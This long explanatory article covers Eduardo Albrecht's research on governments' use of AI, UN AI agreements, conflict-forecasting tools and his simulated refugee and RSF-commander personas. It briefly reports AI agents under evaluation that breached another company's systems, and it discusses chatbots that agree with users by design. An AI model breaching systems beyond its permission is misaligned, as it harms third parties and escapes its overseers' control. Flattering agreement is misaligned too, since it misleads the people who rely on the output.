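# Eduardo Albrecht on AI, the United Nations and multilateral governance

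## Albrecht, the UN's AI agreements and the gap he finds in them

Eduardo Albrecht is a political anthropologist who studies how governments and international organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) to make decisions. He is a professor at Mercy University in New York, where he directs the programme in international relations and diplomacy. He was also a senior fellow at the United Nations University Centre for Policy Research (UNU-CPR), a UN research institute that advises on policy but does not set it. United Nations University's *Eduardo Albrecht* now lists him among former personnel. He received his doctorate from the School of Oriental and African Studies in London in 2010. According to a university biography, Colin Powell School's *Eduardo Albrecht*, he has worked for the governments of Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom and for the World Bank, where he gained experience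 designing AI tools for governance. Oxford University Press published his book, *Political Automation*, in 2025. He also co-founded Dublr.ai, a company that simulates populations for institutions to consult, so he has a stake in some of the technology he writes about.

Interviewed by Wang (2025) in *AI in Government* for Columbia University's School of International and Public Affairs, Albrecht drew the distinction on which most of his work rests. People who talk about AI governance, he said, usually mean governments supervising Meta, Microsoft and other companies. He studies governments' own use of AI to govern, which he calls "AI in governance". A state might have strict rules for commercial chatbots while its own welfare office runs a fraud detector that no legislator has heard of. Albrecht thinks regulators are often unaware of such tools, because local and administrative offices adopt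 them one by one and no elected politician can keep track of them all.

### Political machines

Albrecht's term for an AI system that supports or automates government decisions is a "political machine". He explains the spread of these machines mainly by the amount of data that now exists about citizens. In a podcast interview from the middle of 2026, Ralph Bunche Institute's *Beyond Free Speech*, he sorted that data into four layers:

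- **The body:** fingerprints, facial geometry, vital signs, the way a person walks.
- **Thoughts and emotions:** what software infers from facial expressions or from posts on social media.
- **Relationships:** whom a person knows and deals with, and how they feel about others and about political events.
- **The environment:** a very wide category, in which he puts satellite observation, climate, economic and political indicators, and even relations between states.

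Together the layers make up a digital version of each citizen, and Albrecht argues that the state increasingly deals with that version instead of the person. An official can check a fingerprint match against a finger but has no comparable way to check an inferred emotion, and the citizen may have no chance to object that the inference is wrong. Albrecht bases his case for a right to freedom of thought on this point. His book alternates chapters on each layer with chapters on California, Europe, Africa, India and Kenya. He told his old university, in John Cabot University's *Political Automation*, that he did fieldwork in several regions for the research and interviewed civil rights activists who confront these systems. Such interviews are better evidence of how a system looks to the people who oppose it than of how often it errs.

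No human staff could read this much material, so offices hand the reading to software. In the Ralph Bunche Institute interview, Albrecht insists that the result is "quite mundane", even a little boring. One unit automates a small task, another unit does the same elsewhere, and over decades they automate more complex work, until in some cases almost no human takes part in the decision. He says he is neutral on whether the net effect is good or bad, but he worries about accountability. If the state automates itself one office at a time, a parliament may never have an occasion to debate it.

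He gave his best-known examples in *Political Machines*, a March 2025 essay in The Global Observatory. The clearest is Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare overpayments, which he says sent out thousands of incorrect debt notices and ended in a settlement of A$1.8 billion. The scheme spread a person's annual income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights and treated a mismatch with the earnings they had reported as a debt, so the result could easily be wrong for anyone with irregular work. "Thousands" is a large understatement, because Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court found in June 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. The A$1.8 billion is roughly the value of those debts, which the government had to drop or repay. Compensation in that settlement was A$112 million, and in September 2025 the government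 agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

Robodebt's central calculation was an average and used no machine learning. This fits Albrecht's claim that political machines are mundane, but it also means that a transparency rule written only for "AI systems" could fail to cover his best-documented case.

His other examples are weaker as he states them. He writes that Frontex, the EU's border agency, uses automated profiling to determine who receives extra scrutiny at borders, but national border guards make most of those decisions. His description probably best fits ETIAS, the EU's travel authorisation scheme, which uses automated rules to flag applicants and has a central unit run by Frontex. ETIAS had not started operating when he wrote. He also cites research by the AI Now Institute, a New York research group, as showing that predictive policing algorithms in the United States disproportionately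 target marginalised communities. The institute's best-known study of the subject, by Rashida Richardson, Jason Schultz and Kate Crawford in 2019, covered 13 jurisdictions where police had a record of unlawful or biased practices. In nine of them, the researchers found signs that data from the periods when this happened could have fed predictive systems. That is a good reason to distrust the software's inputs, but the researchers did not measure where the software sent officers.

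### What the Compact leaves out

The UN's general effort on AI took its present shape in October 2023, when Secretary-General António Guterres set up the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence. It published an interim report that December and a final report in September 2024. The final report made seven recommendations, mostly for new institutions: a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, an exchange on technical standards, a network for building capacity, a fund, a framework for data and an AI office in the UN Secretariat. That same month, member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that committed them to creating the panel and the dialogue.

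Albrecht comments on this directly in only three sentences, at the start of the Global Observatory essay. He mentions the Advisory Body's interim report, credits the Compact with "crucial guardrails", and objects that it has no specific provision requiring transparency about the AI systems that governments deploy. In the Compact, states set themselves the goal of promoting "transparency, accountability and robust human oversight" of AI systems, and they call on technology companies to be more open about their own systems. Albrecht does not draft a clause or describe the negotiations, and the essay then turns to political machines.

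He is right about the wording. The goal he quotes applies to AI systems in general, so it covers a ministry's systems, but it does not oblige the ministry to publish anything. His contrast with companies is a little less exact than it looks, because the call on companies comes from the Compact's passages on the integrity of information and concerns things like content moderation and recommendation algorithms on social media. Still, states asked platforms for a degree of detail that they did not ask of themselves. Elsewhere in the Compact, states did make commitments about their own conduct, including safeguards against harm to human rights and surveillance laws that comply with international law, but these help a citizen only if the citizen knows that a system exists.

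The Advisory Body's final report does not fill the gap either, since none of its seven recommendations would require governments to disclose their own systems. An older UN text comes closer. In 2021 the member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI, which says people should be able to learn when an algorithm has informed a decision about them and to ask public institutions for an explanation. Albrecht does not mention it in the essay. It has no more legal force than the Compact, which is a political commitment and not a treaty. Even if the Compact had contained the provision he wanted, a government could have ignored it without breaking the law. Activists would have had some use for the provision as a text to cite, but they could not have sued under it.

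The Council of Europe's convention on AI, a binding treaty made outside the UN, opened for signature in September 2024, the same month as the Compact. States that ratify it must apply it to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf, and must have transparency and oversight requirements suited to the risks. They have more freedom in how they treat the rest of the private sector. This difference is nearly the reverse of the imbalance Albrecht describes. The convention exempts national security.

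The EU's AI Act goes into more detail. Among the uses it classes as high-risk are systems that decide on welfare benefits, assist the police or screen migrants. Public bodies that use such systems must register them, assess their effects on fundamental rights, and tell people when a system helps to make a decision about them. But registrations for policing, migration and border control go into a part of the EU database that the public cannot see, so a profiling tool at a border could comply fully and remain hidden from travellers. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 also postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The Act as adopted in 2024 also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make systems already in use comply.

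Albrecht's criticism holds for the UN's agreements but would not hold for international rules as a whole. In the essay he mentions the AI Act but not the Council of Europe convention, citing only the earlier committee that did the preparatory work for it. The gap matters most where neither instrument applies. The AI Act, for instance, puts no duties on the governments of India or Kenya, both of which have chapters in his book.

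### What the Panel and the Dialogue have produced

The two UN bodies that could have taken up the point did not exist when Albrecht wrote. The General Assembly created them by consensus on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325. The resolution lists transparency, accountability and human oversight among the subjects for discussion, in nearly the same words as the Compact, and limits both bodies to non-military AI.

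The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members and published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026. Its central warning is that safeguards are not keeping pace with what AI can do. Some of the findings bear on Albrecht's argument. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) concluded that many systems that make decisions about individuals and communities are not transparent enough, which makes it harder to hold developers and the organisations that deploy AI legally accountable. Those organisations include government departments. The Panel also found that nobody has turned human oversight into a measurable requirement, which is a problem for the Compact because "robust human oversight" is one of its main promises. The Panel could hardly have proposed the missing provision itself, because its mandate is to inform policy without prescribing it.

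It announced its first thematic brief on 21 September in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*. The brief was about AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI that had breached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. An AI agent is a system, now usually built on a language model, that can choose and carry out steps towards a goal without an instruction for each one. The subject is urgent, but it belongs to AI governance in Albrecht's sense, the control of what companies build.

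The Global Dialogue on AI Governance met for the first time in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries took part, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Beforehand, New York University's Center on International Cooperation had suggested in its *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) that the process aim for a Global AI Governance Roadmap. The Geneva meeting resulted in a summary by the two co-chairs. As Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* explains, the Dialogue produces nothing binding, and states do not negotiate the summary, which lowers its political weight.

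The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where the co-chairs saw emerging convergence: AI's promise for development, the divides between countries in computing power and skills, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for international cooperation. None is specifically about how governments use AI on their own citizens, though civil society groups had wanted the summary to include bans on biometric mass surveillance and social scoring, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue on AI*.

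The states' statements suggest why the kind of provision Albrecht wants would be hard to agree on. Yohannes Eneyew Ayalew, José-Miguel Bello y Villarino and Fleur Johns, writing in EJIL: Talk! (*Dialogue as Governance*, 2026), found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the statement of the Group of 77 and China, the large bloc of developing countries. The EU, Australia and Uruguay referred explicitly to human rights law. The three lawyers thought states might make commitments on only one theme, access to the technology. Every government taking part may want more AI for its ministries, but few may want to publish a list of the AI they use. The next session is in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027.

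### The remedies he surveys

Most of the remedies in the Global Observatory essay come from national or local practice. Albrecht puts transparency first. He argues that people should know when an automated system is making a decision about them and understand how it works. In the Ralph Bunche Institute interview, he proposed something like a freedom of information law for the individual that would show each citizen, in perhaps three simple pictures, what kinds of data the government and its partners hold about them and how much. EU data protection law already gives people the right to access their data, including data that public bodies hold, but they have to know whom to ask.

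He also wants clear procedures for redress when a machine makes a mistake. Robodebt shows how slow redress can be. The government took until November 2019, more than three years after the full scheme began, to concede that a debt calculated from averaged income was unlawful, and it did so only because people had taken it to court.

Albrecht points to Canada for independent audits and impact assessment, probably his strongest model. Canadian federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they put an automated decision system into use, and must publish the result. The assessment is a questionnaire that determines the system's impact level, and higher levels bring stricter requirements for outside review and human involvement. This is roughly the provision that Albrecht finds missing from the Compact, though it covers only one government and exempts national security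 systems.

He says New York City's Automated Decision Systems Task Force adopted a similar approach, but that gives the task force too much credit. It was a temporary advisory group that reported in 2019, and some of its members complained that the city would not tell them which systems it was using. An auditor cannot examine an undisclosed system, so the other remedies depend heavily on disclosure.

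Public registers are the obvious way to show citizens which AI systems their governments use. Albrecht cites Finland's AI registry, where citizens can read about government systems and send comments, though the register that fits this description belongs to the city of Helsinki. He also cites New Zealand's Algorithm Charter, which commits the agencies that sign it to transparency, but signing is voluntary and, as he notes, there is no enforcement. Any register also depends on each office reporting its own tools, and Albrecht's account of political machines is largely about offices whose tools nobody tracks. He says commercial confidentiality and the small budgets of civil society groups add to the problem. The Panel reached a similar view of AI governance as a whole, counting more than 40 types of instrument and finding little evidence of how well they work in practice.

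Albrecht supports all of these measures but doubts that they will be enough. He writes that political machines are too fast and too widespread for any human, elected or not, to keep up with. He therefore ends the essay with an unusual form of his last remedy, public participation, suggesting that AI agents might take part in politics on citizens' behalf.

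## Forecasting conflict at the UN and the case for precaution

Before he wrote about welfare offices and border agencies, Albrecht studied software that the UN might use to forecast where violence will break out. In his discussion paper for UNU-CPR, *Predictive Technologies in Conflict Prevention* (2023), he expects such software to become central to the UN's conflict prevention work, and on the whole he welcomes it. He worries that peacekeepers will either avoid the tools out of caution or use them carelessly. He thinks a common testing procedure could prevent both.

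### From event data to a forecast

One of Albrecht's main examples is the Violence Early-Warning System (ViEWS, now spelled VIEWS), run by researchers at Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO). It starts from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program's record of deadly events, which gives each event's date, place, parties and estimated deaths. VIEWS adds up the deaths in each country for each month. In Africa and the Middle East, it also does this for each grid cell, which measures about 55 by 55 km near the equator.

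The team combines these totals with data on political institutions, climate, geography and economic conditions. Machine-learning models then relate the data from a given past month to the number of deaths one month later, two months later and so on up to 36. Every month the team adds the newest figures and publishes new forecasts. According to PRIO, the forecasts give the expected number of deaths for each country and cell, and the probability that deaths will pass a given threshold.

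Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2024), in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge*, report that 99% of the monthly death counts for grid cells are zero, as are 87% of those for countries. A model that always predicted no deaths would therefore be right about nearly every cell but useless. A cell with a 1% chance of 120 deaths also has the same expected toll, 1.2, as a cell where a low-level insurgency kills one or two people every month. An early-warning officer needs to tell these apart, so the VIEWS team now wants forecasts to give a range of outcomes with a probability for each.

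### The UN's own tools

The tools that UN bodies had built for themselves by early 2023 mostly recorded the present and the past, as Albrecht describes them.

| Tool | Who runs it | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE (Situational Awareness Geospatial Enterprise) | UN peace operations | Incidents and activities that soldiers, police and civilian staff log | A database of events |
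| Qatalog | UN Global Pulse, an innovation unit | Public radio talk shows and Twitter, in 39 languages | Trends in what people are discussing |
| Sparrow | The UN's political affairs department | Twitter | Trends in political opinion, with the noise from bots filtered out |
| Crisis Risk Dashboard | The UN Development Programme | Many kinds of data on risk | An overview for analysts; some versions were adding machine learning to find early signals |

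In 2018 the peacekeeping researchers Allard Duursma and John Karlsrud described how the UN could apply machine learning to SAGE and colour each district on a map by its risk of armed clashes. Five years later the UN had not done it. Albrecht first points to the data, whose quality varies by place and over time, so a district could look calm only because nobody patrols it. SAGE also records events without the conditions around them.

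The danger to informants is more serious. UN analysts in a war zone often depend on local people for information, and armed groups may attack anyone they suspect of talking to the UN. These groups would have even more reason to attack them if they knew that informants' reports helped decide where peacekeepers went. Deleting names from the database protects informants only partly, because a description of an event that only three households could have seen nearly identifies the source.

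Albrecht also cites automation bias, people's tendency to be less critical of a suggestion when it comes from a machine. He takes the point from a 2020 brief by Eleonore Pauwels for the Global Center on Cooperative Security, and gives no example of the bias in a UN mission. Pauwels also warned that conflict prevention could come to rely on surveillance technology from weakly regulated private suppliers.

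Parts of the UN used social media analysis from Dataminr and Predata, private vendors that claim to give early warning of conflict. But internet coverage is often poor where there is fighting, and Albrecht quotes a 2021 study for the UN in which Dirk Druet found few if any such tools precise enough about location for peacekeepers to act on. Albrecht infers from published work that worries like these probably kept SAGE, Qatalog and Sparrow as monitoring tools rather than predictive ones, but he cites no decision by UN officials to that effect.

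### The Mayi-Mayi example

The paper's best example also comes from Druet. The UN mission in the Democratic Republic of the Congo wanted a simpler form for entering incidents in SAGE, so it merged many Mayi-Mayi groups into a single category of perpetrator. Mayi-Mayi is a loose name for local militias in eastern Congo. Many have little to do with each other, and some are enemies.

Suppose one of these groups attacks nine villages in a year, while another, 300 km away, fires on an army patrol once. If the groups have separate labels, a model trained on their records will rate the first as much more dangerous than the second. Once the labels are merged, the data will show one armed group with ten attacks and a territory that covers both areas. The model will probably raise its risk estimate for the second group's home district, and peacekeepers may start to watch people who have done very little.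 If the two groups then fight each other, the database will list the Mayi-Mayi as both attacker and target.

Neither Druet nor Albrecht reports that this happened, and it could not have happened through SAGE while SAGE made no predictions. But the mechanism is plausible, and it also affects systems that forecast by place. The Uppsala programme separates violence involving a state from fighting between non-state groups and from attacks on civilians. VIEWS's headline forecasts cover only the first category, so they would not include a militia's massacre of villagers.

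Albrecht therefore proposes that member states agree on how to calibrate the models through a transparent and inclusive process. He thinks this would also reduce the distrust that weaker states may feel towards forecasts that more powerful states pay for. He uses "calibrate" to mean choosing definitions, categories and parameters, which governments can negotiate. They cannot decide by agreement whether a forecast is calibrated in the statistical sense, which requires that the events it rates at 10% happen about 10% of the time.

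It is less clear that states should agree on the categories themselves. A government fighting several insurgent groups might well want all of them under one label, preferably "terrorist". Druet reports that this word was already causing arguments over the database. The militias and the villages around them have no seat at the UN. It would probably be safer for states to agree only that modellers must publish their categories and show how the forecasts change under different ones. Local people currently have little influence on the models. In PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), a report to a UN-hosted fund that supports the project, the VIEWS team rated the involvement of local and national actors in its work at two out of five.

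### Objections to prediction itself

Albrecht thinks some problems would remain even with good data and honest users. One is what Rainer Mühlhoff, a researcher in Berlin, calls the "prediction gap": a forecast about one group rests almost entirely on data about other people. Peacekeepers might watch a village closely because of what happened in a hundred other villages. The objection is strongest against systems that score individuals or groups. VIEWS scores places and handles no personal information, although the people who live in a high-risk cell still bear the consequences of the score.

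He also describes a "temporal gap". Surveillance immediately burdens the people being watched, while its benefit is distant and only projected. Interest groups could exploit this by claiming large future benefits for whatever they want to do now.

His "uncertainty gap" is less convincing. He argues that predictive models rest on deterministic assumptions and leave little room for human choice. But a 10% risk of fighting does not imply that the outcome is determined, and he himself describes ViEWS as producing probabilities. A stronger argument would be that models learn from the past and therefore predict poorly when people do something new.

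### Measured accuracy

At the end of the paper, Albrecht writes that work with universities has produced tools that "can accurately predict conflict". The evidence does not support so strong a claim. VIEWS had already held a competition to forecast changes in the number of deaths. Hegre and colleagues report that most of the models did worse on common measures than a rule that always predicted no change. Even very sophisticated models tended to miss outbreaks in places that had been peaceful.

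A second competition asked for probabilities, and 13 teams entered. They had to submit their final forecasts for July 2024 to June 2025 before that period began, so nobody could fit a model to the results. PRIO reported that, as of February 2025, Conflictology, one of VIEWS's own benchmarks, led all the entrants for both countries and grid cells. This simple benchmark essentially takes the monthly death tolls of the past year as the range of what may happen next. Two other models were close behind it at country level.

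PRIO (2025) reports a more flattering result, with VIEWS correctly naming seven of the ten deadliest countries of 2024 and six of the ten for 2023. Wars tend to last, however, so the previous year's list would already contain many of the right names. The forecasts for 2026 also seem to follow events closely, as the projection for Sudan more than doubled in a month while the war there got worse. The new projection of 4,300 deaths was still well below the total of about 7,200 that the Uppsala programme had recorded for 2025 up to then. PRIO acknowledges that its forecasts tend to be conservative.

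The EU's conflict risk model has a similar weakness. According to EUISS, the EU's institute for security studies, the model relies heavily on past and neighbouring conflicts and cannot take very recent events into account. These systems can help an aid agency decide which existing wars to plan for. They are much weaker at warning of violence somewhere new, which is what a preventive mission most needs.

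### Approval before use

Albrecht's central recommendation is that the UN adopt the precautionary principle, which roughly means establishing that a risky technology is safe before using it widely. Developers would try out their models in "safe and controlled environments", for which he suggests the UN Futures Lab or the departments for political affairs and peace operations. The models would go into wider use only after "approval", as medical innovations do. He leaves the details to member states, policy researchers and peacekeepers, and does not say who would give approval or what standard a model would have to meet.

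The two departments Albrecht names would also be among the main users. In medicine, the regulator is separate from the manufacturer and the hospital, and the UN would need a similar separation. Member states would be poor judges of individual models because a government could try to block one that forecast violence in its territory.

The minimum standard should be that a model beats a simple repetition of last year's figures on events that happen after its makers submit their forecasts. Few of the models in VIEWS's competitions would have passed. That test would measure accuracy, but Albrecht's main concern is harm. A drug trial can detect harm because patients take the drug, whereas a forecast in a closed trial affects nobody until a commander moves troops or a town hears that war is likely. *Predictive peacebuilding*, from GESDA, a Geneva foundation that tracks emerging science, gives the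 example of people who flee a predicted war and so raise the tensions that start it. A forecast can also prevent the attack it predicts, if peacekeepers respond to it, and then look like a false alarm. A useful trial would have to continue in the field on a small scale, with staff recording what they did because of each forecast.

Albrecht could have started from the ten principles for the ethical use of AI that the heads of UN organisations endorsed in 2022. The principles include doing no harm, but they are too general to determine whether a particular forecast is good enough to justify moving a battalion.

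He accepts that too much caution would lose some of the benefits of forecasting, but he does not estimate how much. *The Promise of Machine Learning in Violent Conflict Forecasting* (2024) lists possible gains for peacekeeping, including better security and quicker allocation of troops, if people can interpret the models. The harm from a year's delay depends on how much a forecast adds to what a mission already knows. It may add little in an established war. It could save many lives before a new outbreak, but current models rarely predict one. Waiting therefore probably does modest harm at present, and would do more if the models improved. Approval would also have to be repeatable. The VIEWS team recently replaced the whole software pipeline behind its forecasts, and under a strict rule it might have had to seek approval again.

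### What the UN does now

The VIEWS team publishes all its forecasts, so anyone at the UN can look at them without approval. Since 2025 they have also been available on the Humanitarian Data Exchange, a platform run by the UN's humanitarian office, where PRIO counted more than 5,500 downloads that year. PRIO knows that several organisations consult the forecasts when making decisions and that the British, German and Canadian governments use them for planning. Because the subject is politically sensitive, these users rarely tell PRIO more, and it has "no means to know exactly what role" the forecasts play. This would be a serious obstacle to Albrecht's plan, because a UN body could approve a model and still be unable to check whether officials trusted it too much.

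The exception is the Food and Agriculture Organization, the UN's food agency, which renewed its contract with the VIEWS team in July 2025. They are working on a fund that would release money before a food crisis, based partly on an index of conflict risk. They aim to feed the forecasts into the decision procedure automatically, as far as feasible. As of February 2026, the fund had not launched.

With an automatic trigger, the fund would be a political machine in Albrecht's later sense. Taking officials out of the decision avoids the risk that they trust a forecast too much, but it also removes their chance to notice that it is wrong. The main human decision would be where to set the threshold. A mistake could send aid to the wrong district, which is serious, but it would not send soldiers there. The fund is therefore a reasonable place to try the kind of staged approval Albrecht has in mind.

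Peacekeeping has moved more slowly. According to GESDA's *Radar Spotlight*, the Swiss ambassador told the Security Council in July 2023 that the Swiss university ETH Zurich and the UN Operations and Crisis Centre were developing a prototype AI analysis tool to help protect civilians and peacekeepers. Qatalog and Sparrow both relied on Twitter, which ended most free access to its data in 2023.

Tshilidzi Marwala, rector of the UN University, shares Albrecht's caution. In *Preventing War Requires Smarter Tools and Stronger Governance* (2026), he argues that forecasting should enhance diplomacy without replacing it, and should not create technocratic power separate from political responsibility. His argument is still a statement of principle, though Albrecht had asked for a procedure almost three years earlier.

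### Disinformation and conflict

Tools that read social media also depend on what people post there, some of which is deliberately false. Sparrow's task of separating bots from people gets harder as language models write more convincingly, and a forecast that used its results could inherit the errors. Fournier-Tombs, Brubaker and Albrecht (2023) addressed the wider problem in *Artificial Intelligence-Powered Disinformation and Conflict*, a policy brief of 8 September that concentrated on Sub-Saharan Africa. They argued that disinformation had surged on social media over two decades and fuelled political conflicts across the region, and that generative AI had given it a new and more aggressive form. The brief came out only about nine months after the launch of ChatGPT, so there had been little time to gather evidence for the claim about generative AI.

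The brief was part of a joint project with Interpeace, a peacebuilding organisation. UNU-CPR describes the project as the first phase of a feasibility study on drafting conflict-sensitive AI policies in Ivory Coast, Kenya and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. It cites Myanmar as the best-known precedent, where the UN condemned Facebook's role in spreading hate speech against the Rohingya. The researchers thought emerging rules, including the EU's draft AI Act and UNESCO's recommendation, generally did not fully account for how AI affects political violence.

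In a longer study that followed, *Disinformation and Peacebuilding in Sub-Saharan Africa* (2024), Fournier-Tombs, Albrecht and Brubaker recommend that social media companies become more transparent and invest more in understanding local information environments, so they can identify and respond to disinformation wherever they operate. They also recommend that peacebuilding organisations examine local media when they analyse a conflict and take the results into account in their projects. Little of this advice is specific to generative AI, and most of it would have been good advice for Facebook in Myanmar. Following it would require companies to spend money in countries where they may earn little, and UNU-CPR has no power to make them do so.

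## The simulated refugee and the simulated commander

In 2023 Albrecht urged the UN to test forecasting software in controlled settings before relying on it. Two years later he ran a small trial of a different kind of software, which answers questions in place of the people the UN wants to hear from. *Does the United Nations need agents?* (Albrecht, 2025), a UNU-CPR working paper of 21 May, presents two "personas", AI characters meant to answer as typical members of a particular group would.

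Ask Amina simulates a middle-aged woman in Metche, a refugee camp in eastern Chad where most residents are Masalit people from Darfur, in western Sudan. Ask Abdalla simulates a young commander in the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), the paramilitary group whose war with the Sudanese army began in April 2023. Neither copies a real person. The project grew out of a class Albrecht taught on AI for conflict prevention, according to People of Color in Tech's *The UN Has Created AI-Generated Refugees* (2025).

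### How a persona produces an answer

The process starts with what Albrecht calls an "anthropologist agent", an AI agent that gathers and organises material about the group. He wants it to find existing research, collect things the culture itself has produced, analyse both within an ethical framework, and keep the collection up to date. For each persona, the agent collected several dozen surveys, reports and articles, and a similar amount of literature, folklore, religious texts, local news and social media. Internet access in Darfur is very limited, as Albrecht acknowledges, so much of the online material probably comes from people in nearby towns or abroad.

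The next step is retrieval-augmented generation, a common way of giving a language model documents to use. The software typically cuts the documents into short passages and turns each into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers. It does the same with the user's question and picks the closest passages. The language model then receives the question, the passages and a description of the persona, and writes a reply in the first person. A video avatar from HeyGen, a commercial service, speaks the reply. People of Color in Tech reported that the language model was GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024 that is far behind current ones.

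Suppose an aid worker asks Amina whether she feels safe outside the camp. The software might find a paragraph in an agency's report about attacks on women collecting firewood, and the model would turn it into a woman's account of her own fear. The answer would sound like testimony, but the aid worker would learn only what the agency had already published.

Albrecht expects more from a mature anthropologist agent, which he thinks could find social patterns that no single document contains. His pilot could not show whether the agent helped, because he did not compare Amina with the same model working without the agent's documents. It is also unclear how much the agent did alone, since he thanks several students for their work on the knowledge base. The agent software came from a supplier, Novapersonas.

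### What the personas are for

Albrecht sees three uses for these personas. Aid agencies could survey personas like Amina when interviews would be too slow or dangerous, as they were during the 2014–2016 Ebola outbreak in West Africa. Since a simulated survey costs very little, an agency could repeat it throughout a project. Diplomats and mediators could rehearse with personas like Abdalla before they meet an armed group. Agencies could also have several personas talk to one another, to see whether a planned project would exclude someone or whether hostile groups might agree on anything.

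### Sixteen out of twenty

He tested only Amina against data. He took 20 questions from four surveys of refugees in Chad, which he had kept out of the knowledge base, and counted an answer as correct if it matched the one refugees gave most often. Amina got 16 right, or 80%.

With so few questions, the 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion from a small sample, runs from about 58% to 92%. Even that range is too narrow, because it treats the questions as independent. But two of them ask whether most of the refugees are women and children, and two others rely on the same figure for children without access to school.

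Twelve of the 20 were yes/no questions:

| Question | Survey result | Amina's answer | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you have anaemia? | Over 80% have it | No diagnosis | No |
| Are you vaccinated for measles? | 96.4% yes | Not sure | No |
| Did you breastfeed your children? | 90% yes | Yes | Yes |
| Have you received an education? | 77% of women no | Yes | No |
| Have you ever borrowed money? | 58% yes | Yes | Yes |
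| Did you buy food with it? | 81% yes | Yes | Yes |
| Are most refugees in your camp women and children? | 90% are | Yes | Yes |
| Do you have school-aged children? | 96% yes | Yes | Yes |
| Are most children unable to attend school? | 83% have no access | Yes | Yes |
| Does your family depend on food aid? | 75% yes | Yes | Yes |
| Do you have family still in Sudan? | 64% yes | Yes | Yes |
| Did your children attend school in Sudan in 2023? | 54% no | Yes | No |

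Amina scored eight out of 12, while a program that always answered "yes" would have scored ten. Amina missed both questions to which most refugees had answered "no". Two questions are too few to establish that Amina tends to answer "yes", or to test properly whether it can answer "no" when it should.

Amina matched the survey on all eight remaining questions. Some were easy, such as where people in a refugee camp get most of their food. Another question was which of four dangers Amina had met on the journey. The most common answer among survey respondents was physical assault, at 36%. Amina named three of the four dangers, and Albrecht counted this as correct.

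The scoring was also harsh in places. Nutrition surveys of this type test blood for anaemia and record measles vaccination for young children. A real woman in Metche might well not know whether she was anaemic, so "no diagnosis" is a believable reply.

The comparison groups are also a poor match for Amina. Two of the surveys date from 2021, two years before the war she is supposed to have fled. A third covered new arrivals at two border crossings in a different province.

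The largest weakness is the scoring rule. Amina gets the same point for saying she has borrowed money whether 58% or 98% of refugees have done so, but an agency planning debt relief mainly needs to know the percentage. A persona that always gave the most common answer also wouldn't be a typical refugee. Having borrowed money, having relatives still in Sudan and having had children out of school there are each the majority answer, but if the answers were unrelated, only about a fifth of refugees would give all three (0.58 × 0.64 × 0.54 ≈ 0.20).

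Leaving the surveys out of the knowledge base did not necessarily keep their figures out. One of Amina's answers included the claim that "nearly 90 per cent" of the refugees were women and children, a statistic that aid agencies had repeated since 2023 and that few refugees would quote. It could have come from another document or from the model's training data, which, as Albrecht admits in a note, outsiders cannot inspect. Yet two weeks later, in a blog post titled *The role of AI Agents in humanitarian action*, Albrecht (2025) wrote that the questions were "not included in her training data", which he had no way to know.

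In the working paper he calls the test a preliminary pilot, points out that Amina might answer the same question differently if asked again, and asks readers to treat the findings with caution. He goes further in the executive summary, where he suggests that such methods "can be accurate in representing real person voices".

### Abdalla and El Fasher

Albrecht assessed Abdalla only by reading the transcript of a simulated negotiation. The negotiator wants safe passage for aid convoys to El Fasher, a city in North Darfur. Abdalla insists on military escorts and resists UN monitors at checkpoints, but accepts that aid should be distributed according to need and proposes inspection teams of RSF personnel and neutral observers. Albrecht finds "tactical pragmatism" in these replies. He does not compare them with a record of real talks or report a rating by anyone who has negotiated with the RSF.

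The RSF had been besieging El Fasher for about a year by then and had cut off most of its food. It captured the city on 26 October 2025. The UN human rights office later documented more than 6,000 killings in the first three days of the final assault and reported that fighters had held people for ransom as they tried to escape. Albrecht could not have known this in May, but he knew what the RSF had done elsewhere in Darfur, and he cites Human Rights Watch on its crimes against humanity.

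Abdalla's politeness is plausible in itself. In May 2023 the RSF's representatives signed a declaration in Jeddah promising to protect civilians and let aid through. A negotiator therefore needs practice judging whether a commander will keep his word and deciding what to do when he doesn't, but Albrecht's exercise stops before any convoy moves. Abdalla also never asks for money, fuel or a share of the aid, so a trainee might expect real negotiations to be much easier than they are.

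Abdalla sometimes drops out of character. When the reporter for 404 Media's *The UN Made AI-Generated Refugees* asked whether the RSF was committing genocide, Abdalla described the allegations of mass killing and rape much as a human rights group might. People of Color in Tech noted that the reporter found both personas' answers "generic and stilted".

In their conversation, Amina and Abdalla agree on food, health care, schools and the safety of women. Amina finds it "encouraging to see someone in his position advocating for these changes", but adds that he must act on his words. Abdalla's unit operates around El Geneina. In the conversation with 404 Media, Amina claimed to have fled the town in June 2023, when the RSF and allied militias were killing Masalit people there in large numbers.

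Albrecht sees "surprising points of agreement" and possible common ground between the two personas. A simpler explanation is that they agreed probably because one language model produced both sides. He asked each persona what it thought of the other's last remark, and chatbots tend to avoid contradiction. Alternatives Humanitaires (2026) argues that vendors build them not to alienate users, which makes them poor at criticism. A mediator who trusted such a dialogue could mistake the chatbot's tendency to agree for a chance of agreement between two communities.

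Albrecht also gets the geography wrong. He places Abdalla in eastern Sudan and at one point describes the RSF as active in the southeast, but El Geneina is the capital of West Darfur, near the Chadian border. He based the avatars' prompts on such descriptions, so the mistake may have ended up in Abdalla's prompt. Anyone from Darfur who checked the text would have noticed it.

### Larger tests of simulated respondents

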